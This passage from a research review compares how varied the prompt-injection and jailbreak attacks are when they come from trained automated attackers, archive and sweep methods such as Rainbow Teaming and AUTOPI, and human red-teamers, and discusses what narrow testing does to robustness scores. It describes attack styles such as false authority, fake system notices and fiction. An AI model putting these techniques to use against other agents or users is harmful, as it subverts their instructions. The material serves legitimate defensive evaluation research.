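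This could also explain why success and variety rose together. The more of the suggested disguises an attacker succeeds with, the more varied its successes will be. One that succeeds 85% of the time must succeed with most of what it receives, so its successes will be about as varied as its instructions. Some of that variety is in the subject of the attacks, because the specific examples differ. The comparison covers only the best attacker for each of three targets, with one training run per setting, so the link between success and variety could easily be chance.

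Padmakumar and colleagues had earlier trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a program as the judge. Those attackers wrote simpler attacks and exploited gaps in the judge more often. This fits the idea that varied goals and instructions help prevent collapse, although the judges differed too.

A reward for variety gave mixed results here as well. In one setting, it made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's and raised the success rate on unfamiliar goals, but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues read attacks from the versions trained with the reward and couldn't identify any new features.

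### Several narrow attackers

These experiments suggest that training for success alone tends to make one attacker's texts more alike, especially if the target stays fixed and the attacker chooses its own strategy. Varying the targets or instructions can offset much of this effect. However, most of the evidence is about similar wording rather than style, and in Tava's third run the attacker lost over a third of its embedding spread but still used four styles.

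A group of separately trained attackers may also be more varied than any one of them. Wen and colleagues found that attackers trained from different random starting points learned different strategies, one polite and another commanding. The defence an attacker is trained against seems to matter too. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints attacks from two RL-Hammer attackers trained against different defences. One wrote long, repetitive requests, while the other wrote short ones claiming permission had already been given. The examples cover only two goals, and the second attacker's examples failed.

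Attackers trained separately can still end up with similar styles. Fiction or a hypothetical situation was the most common style at the end of all three of Tava's runs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also favoured fiction. Both studies trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on goals from the same collection. Repeating a run with the same model may therefore add little variety, and starting from different models might add more.

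## Automated attackers designed to find different attacks

Developers can also make variety an explicit goal of an automated attacker. Since 2024 they have mostly done this in three ways: rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, keeping the best attack for each combination of topic and style, and trying each style on a list. A similarity formula determines what counts as different in the first method, while the other two depend on categories that a person wrote.

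### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a novelty bonus to the usual reward for success. An attack got a larger bonus if it shared few runs of words with the attacker's earlier attacks and if its embedding was far from theirs. Suppose the reward for a success is 1, and one style succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. A novelty bonus of more than 0.1 for the weaker style then makes it the better choice on average. As the attacker uses that style more, the bonus shrinks and the stronger style becomes the better choice again.

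The models were tiny by current standards. The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained to make other models produce toxic text. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the bonus made attacks more varied without reducing their success. Against models trained to follow instructions, it also made attacks succeed more often. But Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two measures used to calculate the bonus.

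Later tests were less favourable. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from earlier ones encourages variety at first but works less well as training continues. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used Hong and colleagues' method as a baseline in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*. The method's attacks seemed varied by the usual measures but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

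Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, proposed a different procedure:

1. A language model writes many specific goals, each with a test for whether an attack achieved it.
2. The attacker receives a goal and an example attack, and writes its first attempt.
3. It writes four more attacks on the same goal, with its earlier ones in view.
4. Each new attack earns more the less it resembles its closest match among those earlier ones.

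Beutel and colleagues also tried to make the similarity score reflect style instead of subject by removing from each attack's embedding whatever the goals' embeddings could account for. If φ is the attack's embedding and P projects it onto the space that the goals' embeddings span, the remainder is φ − φP. This remainder isn't purely style, since it can include tone or length. They penalised long attacks, because attackers could otherwise make their attacks look different by adding irrelevant text.

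The table gives their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Each trained attacker's figures are averages over three training runs. A higher style score means more variety.

| Attacker | Style diversity | Attack success rate (share of attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded only for success | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 0.21 | 69% |
| Specific goals and examples | 0.31 | 89% |
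| The same, plus a reward for any difference from earlier attacks | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, but rewarding only differences in style | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker rewarded only for success produced almost no variety, and each added requirement restored some of it. The last row's score is the least surprising, because that attacker was trained on the same measure. Many of the successes also met only a loose standard, because a general moderation filter judged the attacks. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their specific goals, the two attackers rewarded for difference succeeded only 3% of the time.

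The results for indirect prompt injections are more relevant to agents, but weaker. Success was judged only by whether an attack achieved its specific goal. Adding the reward for different styles raised the style score from 0.56 to 0.62 and the success rate from 32% to 35%, but both changes were smaller than the variation between training runs. Rewarding any kind of difference lowered the style score to 0.50. The specific goals and examples had probably already supplied most of the variety.

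### An archive of topics and styles

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack found for each combination of listed features. Their archive was a grid of ten topics, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells held one prompt. One round of the search goes like this:

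1. A program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's topic, and then its style.
3. The program discards the result if it shares too many runs of words with the original.
4. The target model responds, and a judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful response stays.

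A prompt can be replaced only by another in the same cell, so a style that works fairly well stays in the archive even if another style works better. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

However, a full grid may not contain 100 different attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the third step, 99% of the prompts succeeded, but the search reused effective prompts in several cells. Word overlap within the archive, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Even with that step, copies can still appear elsewhere in the grid, because its filter compares a prompt only with the one it came from.

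The style labels are also uncertain. The program labels each prompt with the style it requested, without checking that the rewritten prompt uses that style. In the AUTOPI experiment, where a newer model received similar requests, Damianakis and Psounis had each successful attack labelled without showing the labeller the request. The labels included the requested technique for 78% of these attacks.

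Later papers have kept the idea but changed the original grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes an archive that keeps several prompts in each cell, and *T-MAP* (2026) describes one for agents that use tools. *T-MAP* reports attacks across a wide range of topics and styles but warns that coverage "is not a definitive measure of true diversity". An attacker could use every style to produce the same sequence of tool calls, such as reading a file and emailing it. Those attacks would vary in style but would show a developer only one of the harmful things the agent could do.

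### A near-zero score for Rainbow Teaming

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that an archive produces varied attacks. It reimplemented 37 published attack methods and scored the diversity of their attacks on GPT-5.2 by the mean embedding distance between successful prompts. Rainbow Teaming scored less than 0.001, meaning its successful prompts were practically identical. The table shows Rainbow Teaming alongside five other methods.

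| Method | How it attacks | Attack success rate (share of requests) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several models develop attack programs | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| PAIR | A model refines a prompt for one request at a time | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| HADES | Harmful content in images | 0.0% | 0.604 |
| Mousetrap | Nested puzzles and disguised text | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| CodeAttack | Requests inside computer code | 22.0% | 0.108 |
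| Rainbow Teaming | Archive of topics and styles | 0.5% | below 0.001 |

Rainbow Teaming's success rate here was only 0.5%. All the published success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the test used 200 requests and that Rainbow Teaming succeeded once. With only one successful prompt, there would be no distance to measure and the formula would divide by zero. The score might be whatever the software returns in that case.

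But HADES has a score of 0.604 without any successes, so the software can't always have followed the stated definition. If the software also counted failed prompts, Rainbow Teaming must have produced nearly the same text for many different harmful requests, which is how Wang and colleagues describe its output. The requests alone would have differed more than that, which suggests that this version of the method was faulty or that its prompts no longer contained the requests.

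Neither explanation refutes the original claim, which was about full archives of mostly successful prompts against older models. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR on a shared set of harmful requests, using the same model to write both sets of prompts. Word overlap was lower for Rainbow Teaming (0.51) than for PAIR (0.74), the opposite of the order in *OpenRT*.

PAIR's high score shows another problem with the measure. PAIR searches only for a prompt that works on the current request, and nothing in the method rewards using different styles across requests. But its prompts cover many subjects, which is enough to move their embeddings apart. *OpenRT* does suggest that the archive method transfers poorly, since the method's success rate ranged from 0.5% to 96.5% across 20 models. A fair test of the archive method's variety would need a current model on which it often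 succeeds, with style labels for the successful attacks.

### A sweep through 132 sub-techniques

The most informative comparison is the AUTOPI experiment, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026. AUTOPI works through their own list of styles, PIAtlas, which divides six classes into 34 techniques and, in this version, 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, the attack proceeds as follows:

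1. AUTOPI tries a fixed attack template that comes with the benchmark.
2. For each sub-technique, a language model receives a definition, an example, the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short attack.
3. If none of these works, the model writes up to three new versions of each. Before each rewrite, the same model, acting as a judge, diagnoses why the last version failed.
4. AUTOPI stops at its first success, or after 529 attempts.

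The main test targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark whose simulated agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with three recent attackers designed to make attacks succeed. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant models. PIMiner attacks a model to build a library of strategies, then draws on that library in later attacks. AutoDojo needs no prior training and has a language model repeatedly improve its attacks on the target.

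They also ran a second version of AUTOPI that skipped the list and only rewrote the benchmark's template, up to 600 times. The table shows the scenarios each attacker broke using about the same computing power, except for AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The technique counts for the three rivals come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes |
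|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full list | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AUTOPI, template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (easier scenarios only) | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| Benchmark's template, unchanged | 10.4% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The attacker in Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AUTOPI, but its attacks were much less varied. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, almost as many presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks.

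The rivals' narrow range probably isn't due to Qwen being vulnerable to only a few techniques. Together, the three rivals covered 28 of the 34 techniques on the list, and AUTOPI covered the other six, including encoding, switching languages and fiction. Every technique therefore appeared in at least one successful attack on Qwen, though some may not have contributed to the success.

The two versions of AUTOPI give the cleanest evidence, because they used the same models and differed mainly in whether they went through the list. With 529 attempts per scenario, the template version broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full version broke 42.9% using 31. In the template version, 99% of the successes kept at least one of the template's techniques. It had found all 20 by the hundredth attempt, and hundreds more rewrites added none. The full version had found 24 by then and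 kept finding more. It seems developers have to ask for variety if they want it, and in this experiment doing so led to many fewer successes.

AUTOPI's successes were also spread unevenly across techniques. Its most common technique appeared in 72% of them, and only 16 successes used scenario framing, the class that includes fiction and role-play. Coverage counts a technique after one success, so covering 31 of 34 techniques doesn't show whether AUTOPI can use most of them reliably.

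### The same list for the search and the score

AUTOPI writes its attacks by working through the list in PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage by counting items on the same list, which favors AUTOPI. They ran several checks to see how much of its lead came from this overlap.

The labelling ignored what each attacker had intended, so AUTOPI got no credit for merely requesting a technique. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each text three times without information about its source, and a technique counted if at least two of the three labels included it. Only about 3% of the attacks in the sweep repeated an example from the list with the goal swapped in.

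A flaw in the labelling may have lowered the number of techniques counted for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. The labelling model's safety filter blocked some requests, and the researchers excluded texts with fewer than two sets of labels. This removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's in the main test, but at most three from any AUTOPI run. The excluded texts could have included techniques that the two rivals seem to lack, but they would need to include many of these to close a gap of nine or ten techniques.

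The difference in sample size favours PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, which had more successes than AUTOPI but used fewer techniques (22 and 21, compared with 31). In samples of 98, AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner falls to 2.5 techniques, partly because samples that small miss many of the techniques AUTOPI rarely used.

About a quarter of AUTOPI's successes also came from its first attempt, the benchmark's fixed template. Leaving out the scenarios where this template succeeded gives a better measure of what the sweep itself contributed. When Damianakis and Psounis did this, samples of 132 successes covered 26.0 techniques for AUTOPI, 20.8 for PIMiner, 20.5 for AutoDojo and 17.1 for Climbing the Hill.

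Only the embedding check did not use the list, and its results depend on which scenarios are included. Across all scenarios, AUTOPI tied with PIMiner under one embedding model and scored lower under the other. When the scenarios that the template broke were excluded, AUTOPI had the highest Vendi score under both models, with 14.9 to PIMiner's 10.1 under the main one. That result supports the claim that AUTOPI's attacks were more varied in general, though embeddings are a weak measure of style.

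These checks make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident of labelling, but they don't show how AUTOPI would compare on a different list of styles. If a rival method had produced a style that PIAtlas lacks, the labelling process would have missed it or assigned it to a style already on the list. Another research group could test this by labelling the published attacks with an independently made list.

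### A smaller benchmark and a harder target

Damianakis and Psounis also ran AUTOPI, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill on IPI Arena, which consists of the 41 scenarios from the 2026 competition on 13 models. Samples of eight successful attacks covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for Climbing the Hill and 8.8 for AUTOPI.

The main reason seems to be that PIMiner's attacks averaged 5.2 technique labels each, while AUTOPI's averaged 1.6. This gave PIMiner the same advantage in small samples as on AgentDojo, where AUTOPI led only in samples of 60 or more. No attacker had more than 13 labelled successes on IPI Arena, so it is unknown whether AUTOPI would have overtaken the others in larger samples. The model that wrote AUTOPI's attacks also refused some of the goals, so 24% of the attempts in the full run had no usable text.

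A developer with time to examine only eight attacks would have been better off with PIMiner's. AUTOPI's simpler attacks are more useful for finding out which techniques work individually, since a successful attack is easier to explain when it uses one or two techniques instead of five.

Damianakis and Psounis tested the hardest target, Claude Haiku 5.5, in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. AUTOPI succeeded in six, and its rivals succeeded in four or five each. AUTOPI's successes covered five of the six classes and nine techniques, compared with four classes and seven techniques for Climbing the Hill. The paper's abstract reports a lead in classes of "between 25% and 400%", meaning five classes against four for the best rival and one for the worst.

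Four of AUTOPI's six successes came from the benchmark's unchanged template, which already covered three classes and five techniques, so its lead depends on only two attacks. These results are consistent with the main finding but barely support it. It is still unknown whether a sweep finds more styles than other attackers do on a model that resists nearly every attack.

### Exploring, exploiting and playing a character

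*ASPIRE*, an automated red-teaming system that He and colleagues built at Google, is also designed to find different attacks, but it searches for combinations of consequence, method and environment. It first maps where an agent reads outside content and which of the agent's tools could do harm. An explorer component then proposes tests of combinations it has not yet confirmed, while an exploiter component repairs promising attacks that failed and checks whether successful ones work elsewhere. After each round, the system updates its map with the results.

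Run alone, the exploiter succeeded a little more often than the explorer but found fewer than a third as many distinct combinations. Together they succeeded in 52.4% of tests, more often than either did alone, and found 96 combinations, compared with the explorer's 81. The exploiter's low count is partly due to the design, because on its own it could use only the ideas from the initial map. The pair may also have run more tests than either did alone, since each proposes up to eight per round.

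The result agrees with the trade-off between AUTOPI's two versions, but it doesn't count styles. The same false claim of authority, used in an email and then in a calendar entry, would count as two combinations. Still, the improvement from using the two components together suggests that searching for variety can supply better starting points for successful attacks.

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to *RainbowPlus* to make the attacks more varied. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt as, for example, a political strategist or a yoga instructor might. The paper's diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

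| Persona | Attack success rate (share of attempts) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| New expert personas, generated to suit the prompt | 23% | 0.62 |
| New ordinary users, generated to suit the prompt | 15% | 0.67 |

Using a single persona raised the success rate but made the wording more repetitive, especially if the persona was an expert. Generating new personas avoided the repetition, and the generated experts still succeeded about twice as often as the version without personas. Similarly, the attacker in Padmakumar and colleagues' study stayed varied while it received a new disguise each time.

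Still, the scores are weak evidence about style, because a yoga instructor and a strategist would use different words even if they relied on the same trick. GPT-4o was also the attacker, the target and the judge, and the results might differ with other models. The personas also don't show how real people with those backgrounds would attack a model.

### Styles that are not on the list

An archive or a sweep covers only the styles that someone has specified. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an archive in which each cell combines one of six strategies, such as role play or false authority, with one of six encodings. No strategy covers text that imitates a system notice or a tool's output, although this structural spoofing was common in the competitions against agents. The search could therefore fill every cell without trying it. *Quality-Diversity Evolution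 for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) also combines strategies with encodings, and acknowledges that its categories make the attacks easier to interpret but the search space smaller.

PIAtlas is much longer, but it came largely from already published attacks and categories. AUTOPI is therefore good at finding which known styles still work on a new model. It could discover a new style only by accident, if the model that writes the attacks didn't follow its instructions, and the labels would probably not cover that style.

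AUTOPI is also limited because it requests only one sub-technique at a time, while most of the human attacks in LLMail-Inject, the email competition, combined at least three classes. The list allows 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 sets of three, far too many to try in every scenario. Damianakis and Psounis suggest testing only the most promising combinations, which would again favour what has worked before.

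Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on a fixed list. ASPIRE starts with common tactics but also has a language model invent methods suited to the agent it is attacking. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that sorts attacks into "species" by how compatible their texts are, without a predefined grid, so new groups can form that nobody has named. But two very different texts can use the same trick, so someone would still have to read the groups to find out whether any is a new style.

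## People, automated attackers and the two combined

Few studies have tested people and automated attackers on the same targets, and most of those count successful attacks without recording their styles. Their results show who breaks more systems but much less about whether people and programs use different methods, because two attackers can succeed in the same scenario with the same trick or with unrelated ones.

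### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that developers test their defences against attackers who are too weak. They attacked 12 published defences: three that add instructions to the model's prompt, three that train the model on known attacks, four filters that look for attacks, and two that rely on something the attacker doesn't know, such as a secret key that the model has to repeat. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

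Four of the defences faced only automated attacks. A summary table lists both people and an automated search for the other eight, but the description of the human contest mentions only five defences. More than 500 people competed for prizes that favoured short attacks. The automated search kept a pool of attacks, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions, and used another model to score each result from 1 to 10. Like Rainbow Teaming, it kept the best attack for each cell of a grid, but the cells were ranges of length and textual diversity rather than topics and styles.

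The direct comparison covers 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The automated search, which had up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

People therefore found working attacks in about nine scenarios where the search found none, and there was no scenario where only the search succeeded. Nasr and colleagues didn't label the human attacks by style, so it is unknown whether either side used styles that the other missed. They report that the search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises such as a fake system log, but they noticed no completely new strategy. Most of the successful search attacks they published describe the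 harmful action as a routine step the agent must complete before it can help the user. Nearly all of these examples come from similar scenarios, so they are weak evidence of clustering.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for caution about their own comparison. The first is that people vary enormously in skill. An open contest attracts beginners and people who send the same text repeatedly, so judging human attackers by the average submission can underrate the skilled ones.

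The average success rates in their results can be misleading. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the agent had no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard was checking for attacks. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, the people attacking the defended agent had more skill or practice, or they kept submitting variations on something that worked.

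The other reason is that an attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program. A program may need many more attempts before its first success and still finish sooner. Counting attempts therefore favours people, while measuring time favours programs.

The number of independent tries also differed. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, and the human side got credit if any of them succeeded, but the search ran only once per scenario. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed 99.4% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help the search a lot, since its results varied widely from run to run. However, the search received the filters' confidence scores, while the contest's participants didn't know that a defence might be present.

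Since then, automated attackers have improved a lot. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, in scenarios from the competition on 13 models. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people on average when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the human average.

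So the best automated attacker now succeeds more often than the average human attack, at least in these scenarios. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the search also beat two of the three individuals but lost to hundreds of people combined. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They didn't test this or compare the styles of the human attacks with GPT-Red's.

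### Manual and automated sessions on Crucible

A much larger study also favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on Crucible, a free website where people try, for example, to make a chatbot reveal a secret or a protected part of a database. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site.

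Users could type attacks into a chat window or send them from a program. Mulla and colleagues inferred which they had done from the logs:

1. They grouped each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, with a new session after any gap of more than five minutes.
2. Simple rules labelled the clear cases. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer.
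3. A classifier picked out other suspicious sessions from features such as the number of attempts and the regularity of their timing.
4. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the suspicious sessions and judged whether a program had produced them.

The procedure labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. According to the paper, a session counted as automated if either model flagged it, but GPT-4o alone flagged 881, so it is unclear how the researchers combined the two judgements.

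In the main results, each user-challenge pair counts once, however many attempts the user made. The number of manual pairs is an estimate from the published averages.

| Sessions the user had on the challenge | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Only automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Only manual | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The first two rows combined give the paper's headline figure of 69.5% for automation. Users with some automation also did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap doesn't come from their choosing easier ones. On many challenges, however, only a few people used automation.

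Part of the gap probably reflects persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and the number of attempts was the most important feature in the classifier. A rule counted anyone who gave up after three attempts as a manual attacker. People who can write a program to attack a chatbot may also be more skilled to begin with.

When people did solve a challenge by hand, they were usually quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is partly because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in two minutes.

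The paper's findings are too inconsistent to show which tasks suit people best. According to the abstract, people have an advantage in creative reasoning. But in the results, people have a median advantage of 13 minutes on challenges that call for systematic exploration, and automation has an advantage of 12 minutes on challenges where the model is connected to other systems. For one of these connected-system challenges, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

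Mulla and colleagues measured success and speed, but not variety. They describe two sessions that fit a common view of how people and programs differ. A person obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a riddle, while a program made 614 attempts at a database, many of them small changes to the same kind of query. The researchers chose both sessions as illustrations, so neither shows what is typical.

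### Suggestions for people writing difficult questions

People and programs can also work together. An early and unusually careful test of this used reading-comprehension questions, not attacks on agents. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages and paid a bonus for each question that a strong question-answering model got wrong. They randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task, most of which included a program to assist them, and collected 2,000 checked questions for each version.

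In the basic version, the worker highlighted an answer in the passage and the assistant suggested a question to go with it. The worker could accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In other versions, the assistant also suggested the answer. It either offered the questions to which it gave the highest probability, or favoured questions that the target model answered badly or with low confidence.

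The table shows the results for an assistant trained on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*. All the workers were trying to fool the model.

| Suggestions | Median time per question | Share that fooled the model | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Likely questions | 54.2 seconds | 3.1% | 41 minutes |
| Questions the model answered badly | 63.9 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
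| Answers and likely questions | 38.5 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |
| Answers and questions the model answered badly | 44.2 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

The assistant clearly made people more successful, but it didn't always save time. In six of the nine versions that suggested only questions, workers were slower than those without help, perhaps because difficult suggestions took longer to check and repair. Workers were faster in all six versions that also suggested answers.

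Bartolo and colleagues describe the share of questions that fooled the model as an indicator of diversity, but they published no direct measure of how much the questions differed.

Their training results hint indirectly that assistance narrowed the range of questions. A model trained on unaided adversarial questions scored an average of 58.8 out of 100 on 12 question sets from elsewhere, while models trained on questions from the 15 assisted versions of the adversarial task scored between 54.5 and 58.4. One would expect this result if the assistant's habits had made the questions more alike. But when the researchers added 2,000 ordinary questions to each training set, models trained on two of the assisted versions scored higher than the model trained on the unaided one. The lower scores may also have another explanation, which is that the assistant's suggestions made the questions more specialised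 without reducing the number of tricks.

### Red-teamers with an AI assistant

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) turned the earlier persona method into a tool for people and asked 11 professional red-teamers from industry what they thought of such help. The red-teamers tried the tool on a chatbot without tools of its own, aiming to make it produce harmful content.

Each participant first rewrote prompts by hand for about ten minutes. They then spent ten minutes choosing topics and attack styles from Rainbow Teaming's lists, and a model rewrote prompts using their choices. In the last half hour, they described their own personas. The model rewrote prompts as those personas might and suggested further changes, which participants could use or ignore.

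All 11 participants were surprised by some of the rewritten prompts and felt they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several found the suggestions useful when they were stuck repeating themselves, even if they didn't follow the suggestions. One, for example, saw a suggestion based on technical knowledge and instead tried a pretext of urgent professional work, which succeeded. Writing about someone else also made some participants more willing to try extreme content. One who wrote in the first person said it "felt too close" and held back.

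These are good reasons to think that suggestions can widen what an individual tries. But the evidence is only self-reports, because Deng and colleagues didn't compare the variety of prompts written with and without help. Participants also all used the tools in the same order, so they had practised and seen a list of styles before they reached the personas. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, who may have judged the tool generously.

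Participants who made more edits to the persona-based prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With only 11 participants, both figures are very uncertain. The pattern may arise because writing new personas left less time to improve existing attacks. AUTOPI's two versions showed a similar trade-off.

An assistant can also widen each person's range of styles while making the group's attacks more alike. If ten people each use two styles equally often, and no two people share a style, the group has an effective number of 20 styles. An assistant then suggests the same three new styles to everyone, and each person uses those three and one of their own equally often. Each person now uses four styles instead of two, but the group's effective number falls to 7.1 because three-quarters of its attacks use the suggested styles. Neither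 of these studies measured both effects.

People can instead supply the ideas and have programs develop them. Mulla and colleagues recommend this, although Crucible users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved fewer challenges than those who only automated. Some users who mixed the two had probably turned to a program after getting stuck, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing is worse. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows general guidance about strategy well, so a team could ask it for styles it rarely chooses by itself.

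Whether a language model makes people's attacks more varied depends on what they ask it for. In LLMail-Inject, for example, one team used a language model, which varied the wording of its emails but not their style. Combining human and automated work may also be uncommon in companies. The red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) reported little use of automated tools and widespread distrust of them.

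### Equal budgets and one list of styles

A fair test would give people, automated attackers and people with assistants the same targets, and compare how often they succeed and how varied their attacks are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. Otherwise, the comparison is like judging two medical treatments by three-year survival for one and two-year survival for the other. A similar mismatch occurs when a scenario counts as broken if any of several hundred people succeeds, but an automated attacker gets only one run.

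Every group should therefore have the same information about the target, the same feedback after each attempt and the same definition of success. Budgets should be equal in money, because giving people and programs the same number of attempts or hours would not make a fair comparison. If a tester costs $60 an hour and makes 20 attempts an hour, each attempt costs $3. A program whose attempts cost 3 cents each would get 100 for every human one. Training costs matter as well. A training run as large as GPT-Red's might be cheap per attack if the company uses the attacker millions of times, but very expensive for a single test. Reporting the results at several budgets, with and without training costs, would show how much the ranking depends on the budget and on whether training is counted.

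To compare variety, the researchers would draw equal numbers of successful attacks from each group and label them by style without knowing who or what wrote them. They should fix the list of styles before anyone attacks, so they can't adjust it to suit the results. Ideally, people who built none of the attackers would write the list, because a system like AUTOPI has an advantage when variety is measured with the same list it searches. Attacks that fit no style should go into a separate category for someone to read.

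A study should compare a hundred people with many separately trained programs, or at least many independent runs, as well as with a single program. To study people with assistants, researchers would need to randomise who gets help and report the number of styles per person as well as for the whole group.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a study of human testers and AI agents searching a computer network for security flaws, shows why it is useful to record who found what. The human participants found 49 different confirmed flaws, between 3 and 13 each. Most people found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. A group total alone would have hidden how little their findings overlapped, and an average per person would have hidden how many different flaws they found together. These flaws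 aren't attack styles, and the overlap may be small partly because a large network offers many places to look, but researchers could count styles of prompt injection in the same way.

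## What a narrow set of attacks does to defences and test scores

An attacker needs only one attack that works. If robustness means how often an agent resists the best attack of any style, a test that leaves out some styles may overstate robustness but can't understate it.

Suppose an email assistant faces 100 scenarios, and attackers try the best possible attack in each of three styles:

| Styles the attacker can use | Scenarios broken | Scenarios survived |
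|---|---|---|
| False authority | 20 | 80% |
| Invented story | 30 | 70% |
| Fake system notice | 50 | 50% |
| False authority or invented story | 40 | 60% |
| All three | 70 | 30% |

Testers who use only false authority and invented stories, and leave out fake notices, would conclude that the assistant survives in 60% of scenarios, when it actually survives in 30%. Leaving out fake notices would not have changed the score if they had broken only scenarios that the other styles also broke.

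Damianakis and Psounis express the argument as an inequality. Let R_c be the survival rate against the best attacker limited to style c, and let S be the set of styles tested. Then the lowest R_c within S is at least as high as the lowest R_c among all styles. In the example, the lowest rate is 70% among the tested styles and 50% among all styles. Even the 50% overstates survival against an attacker who can switch styles between scenarios.

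The argument doesn't hold for an average success rate, because a narrow test can make an agent look better or worse than a broad one would. If testers try each style once in every scenario, attacks succeed 33% of the time on average with all three styles, 25% without fake notices and 50% with only fake notices. If the developer fixed the weakness to fake notices, a test without them would show no improvement.

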